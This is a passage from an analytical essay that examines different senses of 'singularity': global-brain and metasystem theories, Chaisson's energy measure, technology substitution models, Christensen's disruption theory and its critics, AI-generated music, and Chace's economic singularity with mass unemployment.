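In this model, mines and farms take in material, refineries digest it and transport networks circulate it. Police and armies serve as an immune system. The Internet is becoming a nervous system, or "global brain", that will learn and make decisions. A search engine already does a little of this when it ranks a page by the links from other highly ranked pages, because the ranking combines the judgements of many people who never consulted each other. Heylighen imagines that a person might eventually only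 have to think about going home for the network to choose, send and pay for a taxi.

He expects the change soon. In a companion paper, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen writes that it will probably come within his own lifetime, although he has little confidence in extrapolating curves. His main argument is a feedback loop. People leave solutions where others can find and improve them, and some of these solutions improve the means of sharing. Sandberg notes that Heylighen compares this process to a population model of Korotayev's:

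N′ = a(bT − N)N

T′ = cNT

Here N is population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants. The Earth can support bT people. As in Kremer's model, population and technology speed each other up, which produces hyperbolic growth. Heylighen explains the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s as a change of strategy in which parents have fewer children but invest more in each, so technology can keep accelerating without a growing population. This may well be true, but it means that population figures can no longer be used to test the model.

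Many people find the idea of a superorganism alarming because it reminds them of totalitarian states. Heylighen replies that a living system needs feedback and variety, both of which dictatorships suppress. Soviet planners, for instance, issued orders with little regard for their effects and could not work out how many shoes people needed. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants leave the established trails. These examples show that a rigid superorganism would work badly, but they are weaker evidence that nobody will build one.

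A more basic question is whether humanity is joining into one organism at all. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed eight major transitions in evolution in 1995, described a stricter test. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, things that could reproduce independently before such a transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit afterwards. The bacteria that became part of complex cells pass this test, but people do not, because they can still reproduce without the hospitals they rely on.

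Heylighen accepts that humans are probably closer to the cells of sponges and slime moulds, which can survive alone or together. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, he and Donald Campbell concluded in a 1995 paper that humanity was not yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one. By 2007, he thought it mattered more whether the comparison was useful. A useful comparison can explain how the Internet coordinates people without showing that a metasystem transition is coming. Even so, interest in the idea has continued since the early web. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) applies it to language models and asks whether a global brain already exists.

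### Smart's turn towards inner space

The futurist John Smart expects the technological singularity to lead to another, stranger one. Chou (2003), in *Understanding the Singularity*, took notes at a Stanford talk in which Smart distinguished six types:

- **Mathematical:** equations that lead to infinities.
- **Physical:** sudden changes of state, such as phase transitions.
- **Cosmological:** black holes and the Big Bang.
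- **Computational:** the universe considered as a computing system.
- **Developmental:** accelerating change that converges on a particular outcome.
- **Technological:** the arrival of effective machine consciousness.

The developmental type depends on a distinction between evolution, which is random, and development, which is predictable. Smart's example is identical twins, who develop nearly the same body from the same genes but have different thumbprints. He thinks the universe similarly has a predictable path with unpredictable details.

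In Smart's path, each age is shorter than the last. The industrial age lasted 180 years and the information age 70, up to 2020. A "symbiotic" age of close cooperation with machines would then last 30 years, and an age of machine autonomy 10. Around 2060, an AI would claim to be self-aware. Smart also expected computer interfaces based on ordinary language to become widespread in the years from 2020, and that part of the forecast looks right in 2026.

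His more detailed timetable divides the years from 1390 to 2050 into eleven periods, each exactly ten years shorter than the one before, from 110 years down to 10. Historians could easily move the start of the "2nd Scientific Revolution" by a decade or two, so the even steps probably reflect how Smart drew the boundaries more than they reflect history.

Smart expects intelligence to turn to "inner space" after 2060. Computers keep doing more with less matter, energy, space and time, and he sees no reason for this trend to stop. At its limit, the trend leads to a black hole. Smart asks whether advanced civilisations might create black holes that "bounce" into new universes, an idea he takes from the physicist Lee Smolin. Universes would then reproduce through intelligent life, much as plants reproduce through seeds.

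Decades of miniaturisation support only the first step of this argument. Nobody has seen a civilisation turn inward or produce a universe. Sandberg considers it an open question whether metasystem transitions under similar circumstances lead to similar results. Smart's developmental singularity depends on their doing so, which cannot be shown from the history of a single planet.

### Chaisson's many singularities

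In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) tries to put the whole series on one scale. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per unit of mass. Because the Sun is so massive, its immense output averages only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. The human body uses about 10,000 times as much per kilogram. The table converts his figures from ergs per second per gram.

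| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Most animals | 0.3–10 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| World society | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Car | 100 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 |

Chaisson finds that this quantity has risen for nearly 14 billion years, fairly slowly in stars and galaxies, faster in living things and fastest in human culture. On Earth, it is rising faster for machines than for society. He concludes that a technological singularity is real and near, but will be "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, such as the origins of life, many-celled organisms and language.

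Chaisson uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, so the part of this conclusion that says there have been many follows from his definition. His claim that the next one will not be especially important needs evidence, and energy rate density provides little. It rises over the long run but does not mark out the milestones he names. By his own account, human brains use only slightly more energy per gram than chimpanzee brains, although humans have language and chimpanzees do not. A measure that differs so little between the two species is a poor guide to how important the next change will be.

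It is also doubtful that energy flow measures complexity. Birds score higher than people, which Chaisson attributes to the demands of moving in three dimensions, and riding a bicycle scores four times as high as playing the violin. In a comment published with the chapter, Modis calls the measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but says nobody will accept such results, or believe that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal. A 30-gram, 60-watt incandescent light bulb would score 2,000 watts per kilogram, over a hundred times more than a brain.

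Chaisson replies to doubts of this kind that complexity is different from intelligence, and that energy, unlike information, is easy to define and measure in every system. It is less easy in practice, because the result depends on what counts as the system. For world society, he divides all the energy people use by the mass of their bodies, leaving out their buildings and machines, but for a car he includes the whole vehicle. His figures for computers also don't rise steadily. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 32 watts per kilogram and a much later laptop 28, though the laptop is about as capable and far smaller. Engineers often improve a machine by making it use less energy, which can lower its score.

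Chaisson cannot tell from his data whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live alongside them. He thinks coexistence is possible because it followed earlier milestones. Galaxies remained after stars formed, for example, and plants and animals adapted to each other. But he also writes that most complex systems have disappeared and that evolution has "few winners and mostly losers".

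### Has it already happened?

In the essay *The Singularities*, DaSilva looks for past events that meet Vinge's criterion, that developments once expected to take "a million years" happen within a century. DaSilva finds three: the Big Bang, the start of cumulative selection, and the point at which human technology began to build on itself.

Cumulative selection is the strongest case, and DaSilva explains it with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random on 27 keys has a 1 in 27²⁸ chance, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰, of producing a 28-character line from *Hamlet* in one attempt. If it could keep each correct letter and work on the next, it would need about 27 tries per letter, or roughly 750 in all. Dawkins wrote a program that copied a random phrase with occasional errors and bred from whichever copy was closest to the target. The program reached the line in 43 generations,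 which took about eleven seconds, compared with about 10³⁰ years by chance alone.

DaSilva acknowledges that the program had a target and natural selection does not. The comparison with pure chance is also a problem, because before selection began, nothing was slowly producing complex organisms that selection could then speed up. Selection made them possible, which is arguably a bigger change than Vinge had in mind, but also a different one. It was also slow by his standard, since life consisted of simple cells for two billion years.

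*The first major transition* (2026) gives a biological reason to treat the origin of life separately. It argues that every later transition involved living things already subject to selection, whereas at the origin of life, chemistry had to produce replication and selection. DaSilva's argument explains why selection was so powerful once it existed, but not how replication and selection arose, which is the harder problem.

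DaSilva's other two examples are less convincing. If time began with the Big Bang, there was no earlier rate of change to compare it with. Human technology is a better example. Stone tools hardly changed for a million years until, around 40,000 years ago, people began to produce paintings, carvings and musical instruments. Dawkins speculates that a new feature of grammar, such as the conditional clause, allowed people to imagine what might happen. But the first flights and computers came tens of thousands of years later, so this transition, too, was much slower than the century of change Vinge describes.

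Shalizi, the critic of West's growth crises, says in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the Singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argues that the long nineteenth century had the features that futurists expect: rapid and unpredictable technical progress, a disorienting change in human life, and the joining of people with machines. It also had a counterpart to the expected inhuman intelligences in markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale and expand relentlessly, though Shalizi stresses that they are not intelligent in the way people are.

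He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but DeLong, whose output estimates Hanson used, has adopted it. DeLong divides the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. The second stage ends 92 years after Shalizi's Singularity ended, so the checklist dates the change only loosely.

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past transition was strictly a singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. Shalizi might answer that some of those institutions are the inhuman systems he has in mind. The disagreement is about whether people control modern markets and bureaucracies or merely live inside them. Shalizi's comparison captures disruption and loss of control well. But nineteenth-century steam engines did not design better steam engines, so the comparison leaves out the central mechanism of the intelligence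 explosion.

### Who chooses the transitions

Most of these accounts use criteria chosen after the events, which leaves much room for disagreement, even about human evolution alone. Turchin counts two transitions there, thinking and culture. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count one, the arrival of language, and DaSilva counts the start of cumulative technology.

Even the biologists' list, probably the most careful of them, had this problem. Critics objected that its eight transitions did not belong together. Language met the list's main criterion by changing how people store and pass on information, but it did not make people parts of a larger individual. Biologists have since concentrated on transitions that create such individuals. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* applies the same distinction to the future, where AI could transform how information is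 stored and transmitted without combining with people into a new unit that natural selection acts on.

A criterion is more convincing if someone states it before the event. Szathmáry and two colleagues have come close to this by warning of evolvable AI, systems that copy themselves with inherited variations and compete to survive. Boudry agrees that such evolution would be dangerous if uncontrolled but thinks they overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. They distinguish systems that people breed under control from systems that evolve in an open digital ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but note that it lacks measurable thresholds. Without them, observers could disagree in hindsight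 about when the transition took place.

### Thresholds above human intelligence

If earlier minds went through several transitions, human-level minds may go through several more. The fullest description of such a series is fictional and comes from Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project whose contributors include Sandberg. The project's *Singularities, Toposophy, and Singularity Levels* describes a far future in which superhuman intelligence turns out to be "a multi-level affair".

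The scale dates from 2001. Ordinary humans are below level 1, and Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels* describes six levels above them.

| Level | Mind | Typical hardware or technology |
|---|---|---|
| SI:1 | Thinks thousands of times faster than a human and solves problems no human can | Often a human-sized body |
| SI:2 | Stands to SI:1 as SI:1 stands to humans | An advanced cyborg body |
| SI:3 | Largely incomprehensible to all lower levels | A computer the size of a moon; crude wormholes |
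| SI:4 | The first of the "AI gods" | Several moons, or a computer the size of Jupiter |
| SI:5 | Perhaps the last level with individuality as we know it | Many Jupiter-sized computers; sealed artificial universes |
| SI:6 | A cosmic mind | Thousands of such computers; universes that others can enter |

Minds can improve gradually within a level, from 1.1 to 1.2 for example, but to reach the next level they need new forms of thought as well as more hardware. For every mind that ascends to godhood, a thousand fail, disappear or become dangerous, and for each of those a thousand never leave their original level. The characters disagree about a seventh level. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011) describes theories that it is impossible, that the existing gods have followed a dead end, and that any mind that reaches it goes insane.

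The Orion's Arm scale is a thought experiment, not evidence about real AI, but it separates greater intelligence from continuing acceleration, two ideas that often go together. Unlike the machines in Good's intelligence explosion, a mind in Orion's Arm can become far more intelligent than any human and then spend a very long time at the next barrier. An intelligence explosion could therefore plateau, leaving a world of superhuman minds in which progress is slow again. The scale also makes the prediction horizon relative, because a mind at SI:1 has the same difficulty predicting SI:2 that humans have predicting SI:1.

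The rule that each level is incomprehensible from below is harder to defend. In the stories, lower minds cannot measure a higher mind's level and must largely take its word for it. This is convenient for fiction, but the rule is almost useless as a forecast because nobody below can check it. Nor can the rule be absolute, because characters can observe how large the higher minds are and some of what they build. Such partial understanding is closer to real experience, since people who cannot predict a chess computer's moves can still safely predict that it will beat them.

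Nothing so far shows that intelligence above the human level comes in steps. The best argument for steps is the history of animal minds. In Turchin's account, animals with fixed reflexes could not learn from experience, however elaborate their nerve nets became, until their brains could form new connections. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* similarly looks for changes in structure that opened up possibilities for later species. Such changes can have ordinary causes. Chromosomes, for example, may have spread because they helped linked genes copy together, and they made complex networks of genes possible only later. But past steps do not show that there are more to come, or how many.

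However, Chaisson cites research that finds the human brain to be hardly more than a scaled-up primate brain. If that is right, the large gap between human and chimpanzee abilities did not require a fundamentally new kind of brain, though it may have required language and culture. Chalmers's sequence from human-level AI to superintelligence describes increasing levels of ability and does not require barriers between them.

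A barrier like those in Orion's Arm might be detectable if an AI system stopped improving despite far more computing power, then improved quickly after a redesign. Even this would be ambiguous, because ordinary technologies follow the same pattern when one S-curve levels off and another begins.

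## Disruptive singularities in single industries

Digital photography replaced film for most people within about ten years, after about 25 years in which few of them had noticed it. Film manufacturers who projected future sales from past ones were soon badly wrong. Some futurists and business teachers call a replacement like this a singularity, although no superhuman mind appears and the world economy grows about as fast afterwards as before. Hanson uses the word for a similar break in trend across the whole economy rather than in one industry.

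### A singularity with a small "s"

This usage owes most to Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008. DW's *Hyping the future* describes the organisation, which isn't actually a university, as a cross between a PR agency for new technology, a seller of short courses to managers and a business incubator. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* describes it as executive education for leaders. It teaches that technology is advancing exponentially and that nearly every industry therefore faces disruption. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015), Diamandis warned, "Beware the Kodak moment". The phrase "Kodak moment" came from an old advertising slogan for the film company, which had gone bankrupt three years earlier.

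Singularity University took its name from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* but gives the word a different meaning. It defines a singularity as any technological breakthrough, past or future, with indirect consequences too large or complex for anyone to understand fully when it occurs. There can therefore be many singularities, and some have already happened. The definition does not require the breakthrough to be fast, to improve exponentially or to replace anything. It also excludes very little, since hardly anyone has fully understood the consequences of a major invention at the start.

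In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood gives a narrower account of the school's usage. He says the school uses "singularity" more or less as a synonym for the rapid disruption that follows when a new technology becomes more useful than an old one. His example is digital photography. Progress disappoints enthusiasts at first, then becomes so fast that observers ask why nobody warned them. Wood calls this a lower-case singularity and reserves the capital letter for a break in the whole of human history. In *The Singularity*, Wood (2023) also writes of "singularities in particular areas of life".

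Wood's account fits what the school teaches better than the school's own definition does, but the two cover different events. X-rays had enormous medical consequences but didn't displace an earlier way of seeing inside the body, so they are a singularity only by the school's definition. A new size of disk drive that replaces the old one fits Wood's account, even if few people outside the industry notice. The school also uses the term inconsistently. Its podcast episode *Principles of Singularity*, with Wood as the guest, discusses machines with general intelligence and whether people should merge with them.

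"Disruptive singularity" is a convenient name for the lower-case meaning, but it has no standard definition and writers use it loosely. Similar wording often refers to the Singularity itself, so readers have to work out whether an author means one industry or everything. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) describes the general concept as a unique, "disruptive" event with deep and irreversible implications. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, calls a technological singularity a "major disruptive event". The "cataclysmically disruptive technologies" in the subtitle of Wood's *The Singularity Principles* (2022) are those that could transform the whole human condition.

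### From one per cent of the market to ninety

Two curves lie behind a fast replacement. One is the performance of the new technology, and the other is its share of the market.

Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975 that recorded about 10,000 pixels. Good consumer cameras in 2000 recorded about three million, a doubling every three years. At that steady rate, a camera in mid-1987, halfway through the period, would have had only 6% as many pixels as one in 2000. Exponential improvement can look like failure for a long time because the early doublings add little to a technology that starts far behind.

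Customers compare a new product, such as the digital camera, with the old one on price, quality and convenience, and switch when the new one suits them better. This happens earlier for some customers than for others. A newspaper photographer with a deadline had more reason to switch early than someone who shot one roll of film on holiday each year. The market therefore changes over several years, even if each customer switches abruptly.

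John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, published a simple model of this process in 1971. If F is the new technology's share of the market, then

F/(1 − F) = e^(at + b)

The left side is the ratio of new to old, t is time, a sets how fast the ratio grows, and b sets where it starts. The ratio grows exponentially, while the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. One explanation is that people imitate each other. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few people are left to convert.

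The table shows a technology that starts with 1% of the market, with a ratio that doubles every year.

| Year | Ratio of new to old | Share of market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | 41 | 98% |

The technology reaches 50% after about 6.6 years and 90% about 3.2 years later. It gains one percentage point in the first year and 17 in the seventh, although the ratio doubles every year. The curve has no finite-time singularity, so "singularity" is only a metaphor here for what happens to people who sell the old product.

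The speed of replacement depends entirely on the doubling time. If the ratio doubled every three years, the technology would take 20 years to reach half the market and almost another ten to reach 90%. Most people would call that gradual. Nobody has said how short the doubling time must be for a replacement to count as a disruptive singularity.

Film declined quickly by this standard. According to the Photo Marketing Association, a trade body, Americans bought close to a billion rolls a year around 2000 and only about 20 million in 2011, a 98% fall, or a halving every two years. Late in a replacement, the old product's share shrinks at nearly the same rate as the ratio grows, so these figures suggest the ratio doubled about every two years. The comparison is rough because roll sales are not a market share, and people take far more pictures when each one costs them nothing. Manufacturers also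 had little warning from sales figures, which were still near their peak 25 years after Sasson's camera.

Fisher and Pry assumed that once a technology has a few per cent of a market, it will go on to take the rest. This assumption makes forecasting easy, but it is the weakest part of the model, because a third competitor can interrupt the process. Shipments of digital cameras peaked at about 121 million in 2010 and had fallen to around 8 million by 2023, because people used their phones instead. Photography thus had two breaks in quick succession, a small example of the chain of S-curves that Kurzweil found in computing. Energy markets nearly always have more than two competitors, so researchers have had to extend the model to cover them.

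The second half of a replacement also does not have to mirror the first. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, let the strength of imitation change over time, which produces lopsided curves as well as symmetrical ones. Even when the curve is symmetrical, early forecasts are sensitive to the estimated doubling time. If the true doubling time in the example were 18 months instead of a year, the halfway date would move from 6.6 years to about ten, and it is hard to tell the two doubling times apart while the new product has only 1 or 2% of sales.

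### Christensen's different claim

The word "disruptive" comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who wrote about disruptive technologies in 1995 and developed the idea in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his theory, established firms improve their products every year for their most demanding and profitable customers, until the products do more than ordinary customers need. A newcomer can then sell something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. The established firms see little profit in that business and leave it alone. The newcomer keeps improving its product until it is good enough for the main market, and by then the established firms struggle to respond.

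Steady improvement is enough for disruption in Christensen's sense, provided it outpaces what customers need; exponential growth is not required. Not every revolutionary technology is disruptive by his definition. The first cars were not, because they were expensive luxuries that did not threaten most makers of horse-drawn vehicles. Mass production later made cars cheap enough to compete. Under Singularity University's definition, the car could have counted as disruptive from the beginning.

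Digital photography fits Christensen's theory only in part. Early digital cameras took worse pictures than film, as the theory predicts, but some cost more than $10,000 and sold to professionals rather than at the bottom of the market. Kodak did not ignore the technology either. One of its engineers had invented the digital camera, and in 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. But selling cameras earned it far less than selling and developing film. Fujifilm faced the same collapse in demand and survived by expanding into other businesses. A substitution curve can describe the fall of film, but it cannot explain why Kodak went bankrupt and Fujifilm did not.

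### Lepore, Christensen and 77 cases

Christensen based his early work mainly on the disk drive industry of the 1970s and 1980s. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, the historian Jill Lepore essentially fact-checked his case studies and found them weak in several ways, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*. For example, Christensen had described the disk drive maker Seagate as slow to adopt smaller drives, but Lepore noted that its sales doubled between 1989 and 1990. She also thought the theory was much better at explaining failures afterwards than at predicting them.

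Christensen replied in an interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek*. He agreed that people used the word "disruption" far too freely, but accused Lepore of dishonesty and said he had already dealt with her points in later books and articles. It is reasonable to ask critics to judge the latest version of a theory, but revisions can also make a theory harder to refute. Christensen originally did not regard the iPhone as disruptive. Andrew King of the Tuck School of Business recounts on EIX that Christensen later decided it was disruptive to personal computers, but not to other phones.

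Christensen also argued that the measures used in statistical tests were too crude for his theory, and that it should be tested by studying many historical cases. King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did this in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They collected all 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of the interview. For each of four elements of the theory, the table gives the number of cases that fitted and an example of one that didn't.

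| Element | Cases that fit | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 | Local butchers had used the same tools and methods for decades |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | Hand animation lost to computers because it was too expensive |
| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 | US airlines could not legally compete on price until 1978 |
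| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 | Department stores coexisted with catalogue sales |
| All four | 7 | – |

The seven included Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. This is a poor result, because the sample should have favoured the theory. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King's later essay on the study, points out that the cases were Christensen's own examples rather than a random selection. If the four elements had occurred independently at the rates in the table, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven is not many more, so there is little sign that the elements tend to occur together as the theory implies.

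Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reads the result more cautiously, because King and Baatartogtokh took the theory very literally. This objection has some merit, since excess improvement alone rules out 60 of the cases, and a version of the theory without it might do much better. Experts can also disagree about what counts as excess. When King and Baatartogtokh asked whether surgery had gone beyond what patients needed before endoscopy appeared, a doctor questioned what that would mean, asking "too little risk of death?"

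The review is also relevant to whether disruptive singularities will occur across the economy. Even on a list of 77 supposed disruptions, established firms avoided serious trouble in 29 cases. Some new technologies never took over. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt other forms of medical imaging. Instead, the older X-ray technology improved, magnetic resonance imaging arrived, and ultrasound settled into specialised uses such as pregnancy scans. Christensen had also expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace 2.5-inch ones, but by 2015 the larger drives dominated and nobody made the smaller ones. A new technology can therefore win a few per cent of a market without going on to win the rest, contrary to what Fisher and Pry assumed.

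King and Baatartogtokh did not measure how fast technologies improved or spread, so they did not test Singularity University's claim about exponential growth. A fair test would need a list of exponentially improving technologies made before anyone knew which would succeed. The shift from film to digital cameras is a striking example partly because everyone already knows the outcome.

### Songs uploaded and songs played

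Nobody yet knows how the rise of AI-made music will turn out. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. But they account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning nobody was really listening.

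Whether music has passed its crossing point therefore depends on what one counts. AI has drawn level with human musicians in uploads but is still near the bottom of the curve in streams. If the ratio of AI streams to other streams doubled every year, AI music would reach half of all streams in five to seven years. If 85% of AI music streams were still fraudulent, genuine plays would make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams, and reaching half would take eight or nine years at the same rate. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because one report cannot show how fast the ratio is growing or whether it will keep growing.

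Uploads are a poor measure of how far AI music has replaced human music. A program can produce another song at almost no cost, so the number of songs can rise enormously without listeners changing their habits. Film sales were a better measure of replacement, because a customer who bought a digital camera usually stopped buying film. Streams are also an imperfect measure of demand, partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which lowers their share. The count also covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it leaves out songs that musicians made partly with AI.

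So far this looks more like a large increase in supply than a replacement. It could become a replacement, for example if listeners turned out not to care who made their background music. But a company can slow or redirect a disruption by deciding what to recommend, and a curve based only on the technology's rate of improvement leaves out such decisions.

### Whether many breaks make a Singularity

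*Exponential Technology Convergence* summarises an argument by Diamandis and his co-author Steven Kotler that a single exponential technology disrupts products, services and markets, as when Netflix beat the video rental chain Blockbuster. They think converging technologies also sweep away the structures that support those markets, such as supply chains, professions and regulations. The think tank RethinkX similarly argues that new products are often not like-for-like substitutes for old ones, and that feedback between industries lets disruptions transform whole societies.

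Even a large number of disruptions in single industries would not add up to a larger break unless they had a common cause or set each other off. Suppose an economy has 100 industries, and each goes through one ten-year replacement per century. If the replacements begin at random times, about ten are under way at any moment. People in each industry experience a sharp break, while the economy as a whole has a steady rate of turnover. If all 100 began in the same decade, almost everything would change together.

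Wood accepts that many disruptions are important but says that they fall short of the Singularity. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines the Singularity by four conditions:

- It is an unprecedented, radical break in the history of humanity.
- AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than people trigger it.
- Once it starts, it lasts a decade at most.
- Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

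Digital photography might meet the condition about speed, if the change is timed from the crossing point. But it was not a break in the history of humanity, superhuman AI did not cause it, and by the late 1990s its main outcome, the decline of film, was not hard to foresee. Eden reaches a similar result using acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as criteria. An industry can go through acceleration and discontinuity on a small scale without any sign of superintelligence.

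Part of this disagreement is only about the definition of "Singularity". If the Singularity requires superintelligence, then no number of disruptions to industries such as cameras, music and disk drives can amount to one, however much they change the world. Wood has a practical reason for insisting on this requirement. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, he lists "singularity term overloading" among the confusions that stop people from taking superintelligence seriously. Someone who hears the word applied to a new kind of camera may reasonably conclude that there is not much to worry about.

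Disruptions in single industries may help bring about the Singularity. Wood describes the arrival of human-level AI as one step in a sequence, and expects advances in computers, networks, brain interfaces and biotechnology to speed each other up. Photography is a modest example of this. Cheap digital cameras filled the web with pictures, and researchers used millions of them to train the image-recognition networks behind the deep learning breakthrough of around 2012. Film sales were collapsing at the time for reasons unrelated to AI.

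Few disruptions have a link like this. A new way to rent films, for example, does little to improve the technology that will replace it. AI differs from most earlier technologies because it can enter many industries at about the same time, which would give their disruptions a common cause, and because it can help improve AI itself. Only the second involves the feedback that Good described. Without that feedback, AI could disrupt nearly every industry in a decade and still leave a world that people understand, with new firms in place of the old ones and many people in different jobs or none.

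## Separate singularities for the economy and other areas of life

If AI disrupts every industry at once, most people could lose their paid work even if they still understand the machines. The British writer Calum Chace calls this the economic singularity and distinguishes it from the technological singularity, by which he means the arrival of superintelligence. Other writers have added singularities for politics, the environment, oil and death.

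### Chace's two singularities

Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, doubted that capitalism and liberal democracy would keep working once machines did most jobs. He thought the event deserved to be called a singularity because he found it very hard to see what could replace these systems, or how to get there without turmoil. In Forbes, Chace (2025) defines this singularity as the moment when there are no longer any jobs for the vast majority of people. They would still look after their families and pursue their own projects, but nobody would pay them for it.

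Chace starts his argument with horses. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today, because engines replaced muscle. People stayed employed because they could move to work that needed thought. AI now does some of that work, and Chace sees no reason why people rather than machines should get the new jobs that a growing economy creates. Unless AI development stops or reaches a "silicon ceiling", he expects machines eventually to do everything people do for money, and to do it better, faster and more cheaply.

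Chace expects the economic singularity to come a few years before superintelligence, though he says nobody knows. He reasons that there is more to life than jobs, so a machine could do all paid work and still lack other human abilities. This order is one of the less secure parts of his account, because AI research is also a paid job. If machines can do every paid job, they can already design better machines, and the feedback that Good described can begin. It might even begin earlier, since software that writes software may arrive before robots that can repair an old house.

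### Why automation has not ended paid work

*Disbelieve?* (2024), an essay on David Wood's blog dw2, sets out economists' good reply to fears of mass unemployment. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes them better at others, and the resulting growth increases demand for goods and services. A system that reads scans and blood tests, for example, may give a doctor more time to talk to patients.

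Suppose a product takes ten tasks of one hour each, and machines take over nine of them at almost no cost. A worker who used to make one product in ten hours can now make ten. If customers buy ten times as many at the lower price, nobody has to leave the industry. If they buy only five times as many, half the workers have to find something else to do. The tenth task is usually worth more than before, because every product still needs it. But if a machine that costs $2 an hour to run learns the tenth task, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 an hour to do it.

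In the example, pay holds up until the last task and then collapses. Chace expects a similarly sudden change across the whole economy, rather than a gradual rise in unemployment as one profession after another disappears. He thinks that as long as people can do some jobs that machines cannot, nearly everyone will find work, though they will have to change jobs more and more often. When machines can do the last of those jobs, an "avalanche" will take the economy from full employment to full unemployment. Hanson's picture of rising water flooding a plateau of human jobs leads to the same conclusion.

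Wood describes three ways in which the economists' reply could fail:

- Machines may learn the tasks that people were supposed to move into, including those that need creativity or a reassuring tone of voice.
- The remaining human tasks may be few or badly paid. Some people still wash cars by hand because they cost less than a machine. Uber drivers earn less than taxi drivers used to, when customers paid extra for their knowledge of the streets.
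- Companies may spend their savings on more machines instead of hiring people.

The example of the car washers suggests that the same end could come more gradually, because most people could keep their jobs and still be unable to live on the pay. Wood thinks an early wave of this may already have begun, and cites growing inequality. His version would give governments more warning than Chace's.

Economists also have a stronger argument, from comparative advantage, that neither writer really answers. Even if machines were better at everything, it would make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. However, this guarantees only that people will have some work, not that it will pay a living wage. If machines are cheap to copy, pay for the remaining work falls towards the cost of running one. Something like this happened to horses once they cost more to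 feed than they could earn. But horses took decades to disappear from farms and streets, so they are a better precedent for the economic singularity than for the avalanche.

### What would replace wages

Many people who expect mass unemployment favour a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, equal payment to everyone. In 2015 Chace thought that even Americans would accept one once most of them were unemployable, but that it would not be enough. He feared that a small minority would own most of the wealth, do all the economic activity and eventually separate itself from everyone else. He cited the historian Yuval Harari, who says humanity may divide into "the gods and the useless".

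Chace now objects to the words "universal" and "basic" in "universal basic income". He argues that a universal income would give the same amount to people with different needs, such as a young person starting out and a single mother with a disabled child, and that a basic income would be too little in a society where machines produce enormous wealth. He wants the owners of the machines to fund a generous income for everyone. Nationalisation is one way to do this, but he thinks wholly socialised economies perform badly, so he leans towards taxing the owners.

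Chace hopes that "abundance" will make the tax bearable. Labour is the largest cost in most products, and automation removes it. Solar power should make energy very cheap, and Spotify has already made music almost free. But a house needs land and materials, so it can't be copied at almost no cost as a song can. In *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, which he published on his website in 2026, Chace accepts that some of these costs will remain.

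It is also unclear why the owners would agree. Chace argues that the machines would be useless to their owners if everyone else starved, because the owners would have no customers. This argument is weak because the owners could trade with one another or use the machines to supply themselves. The discussion paper leaves open whether voters can keep their power when the economy no longer needs them.

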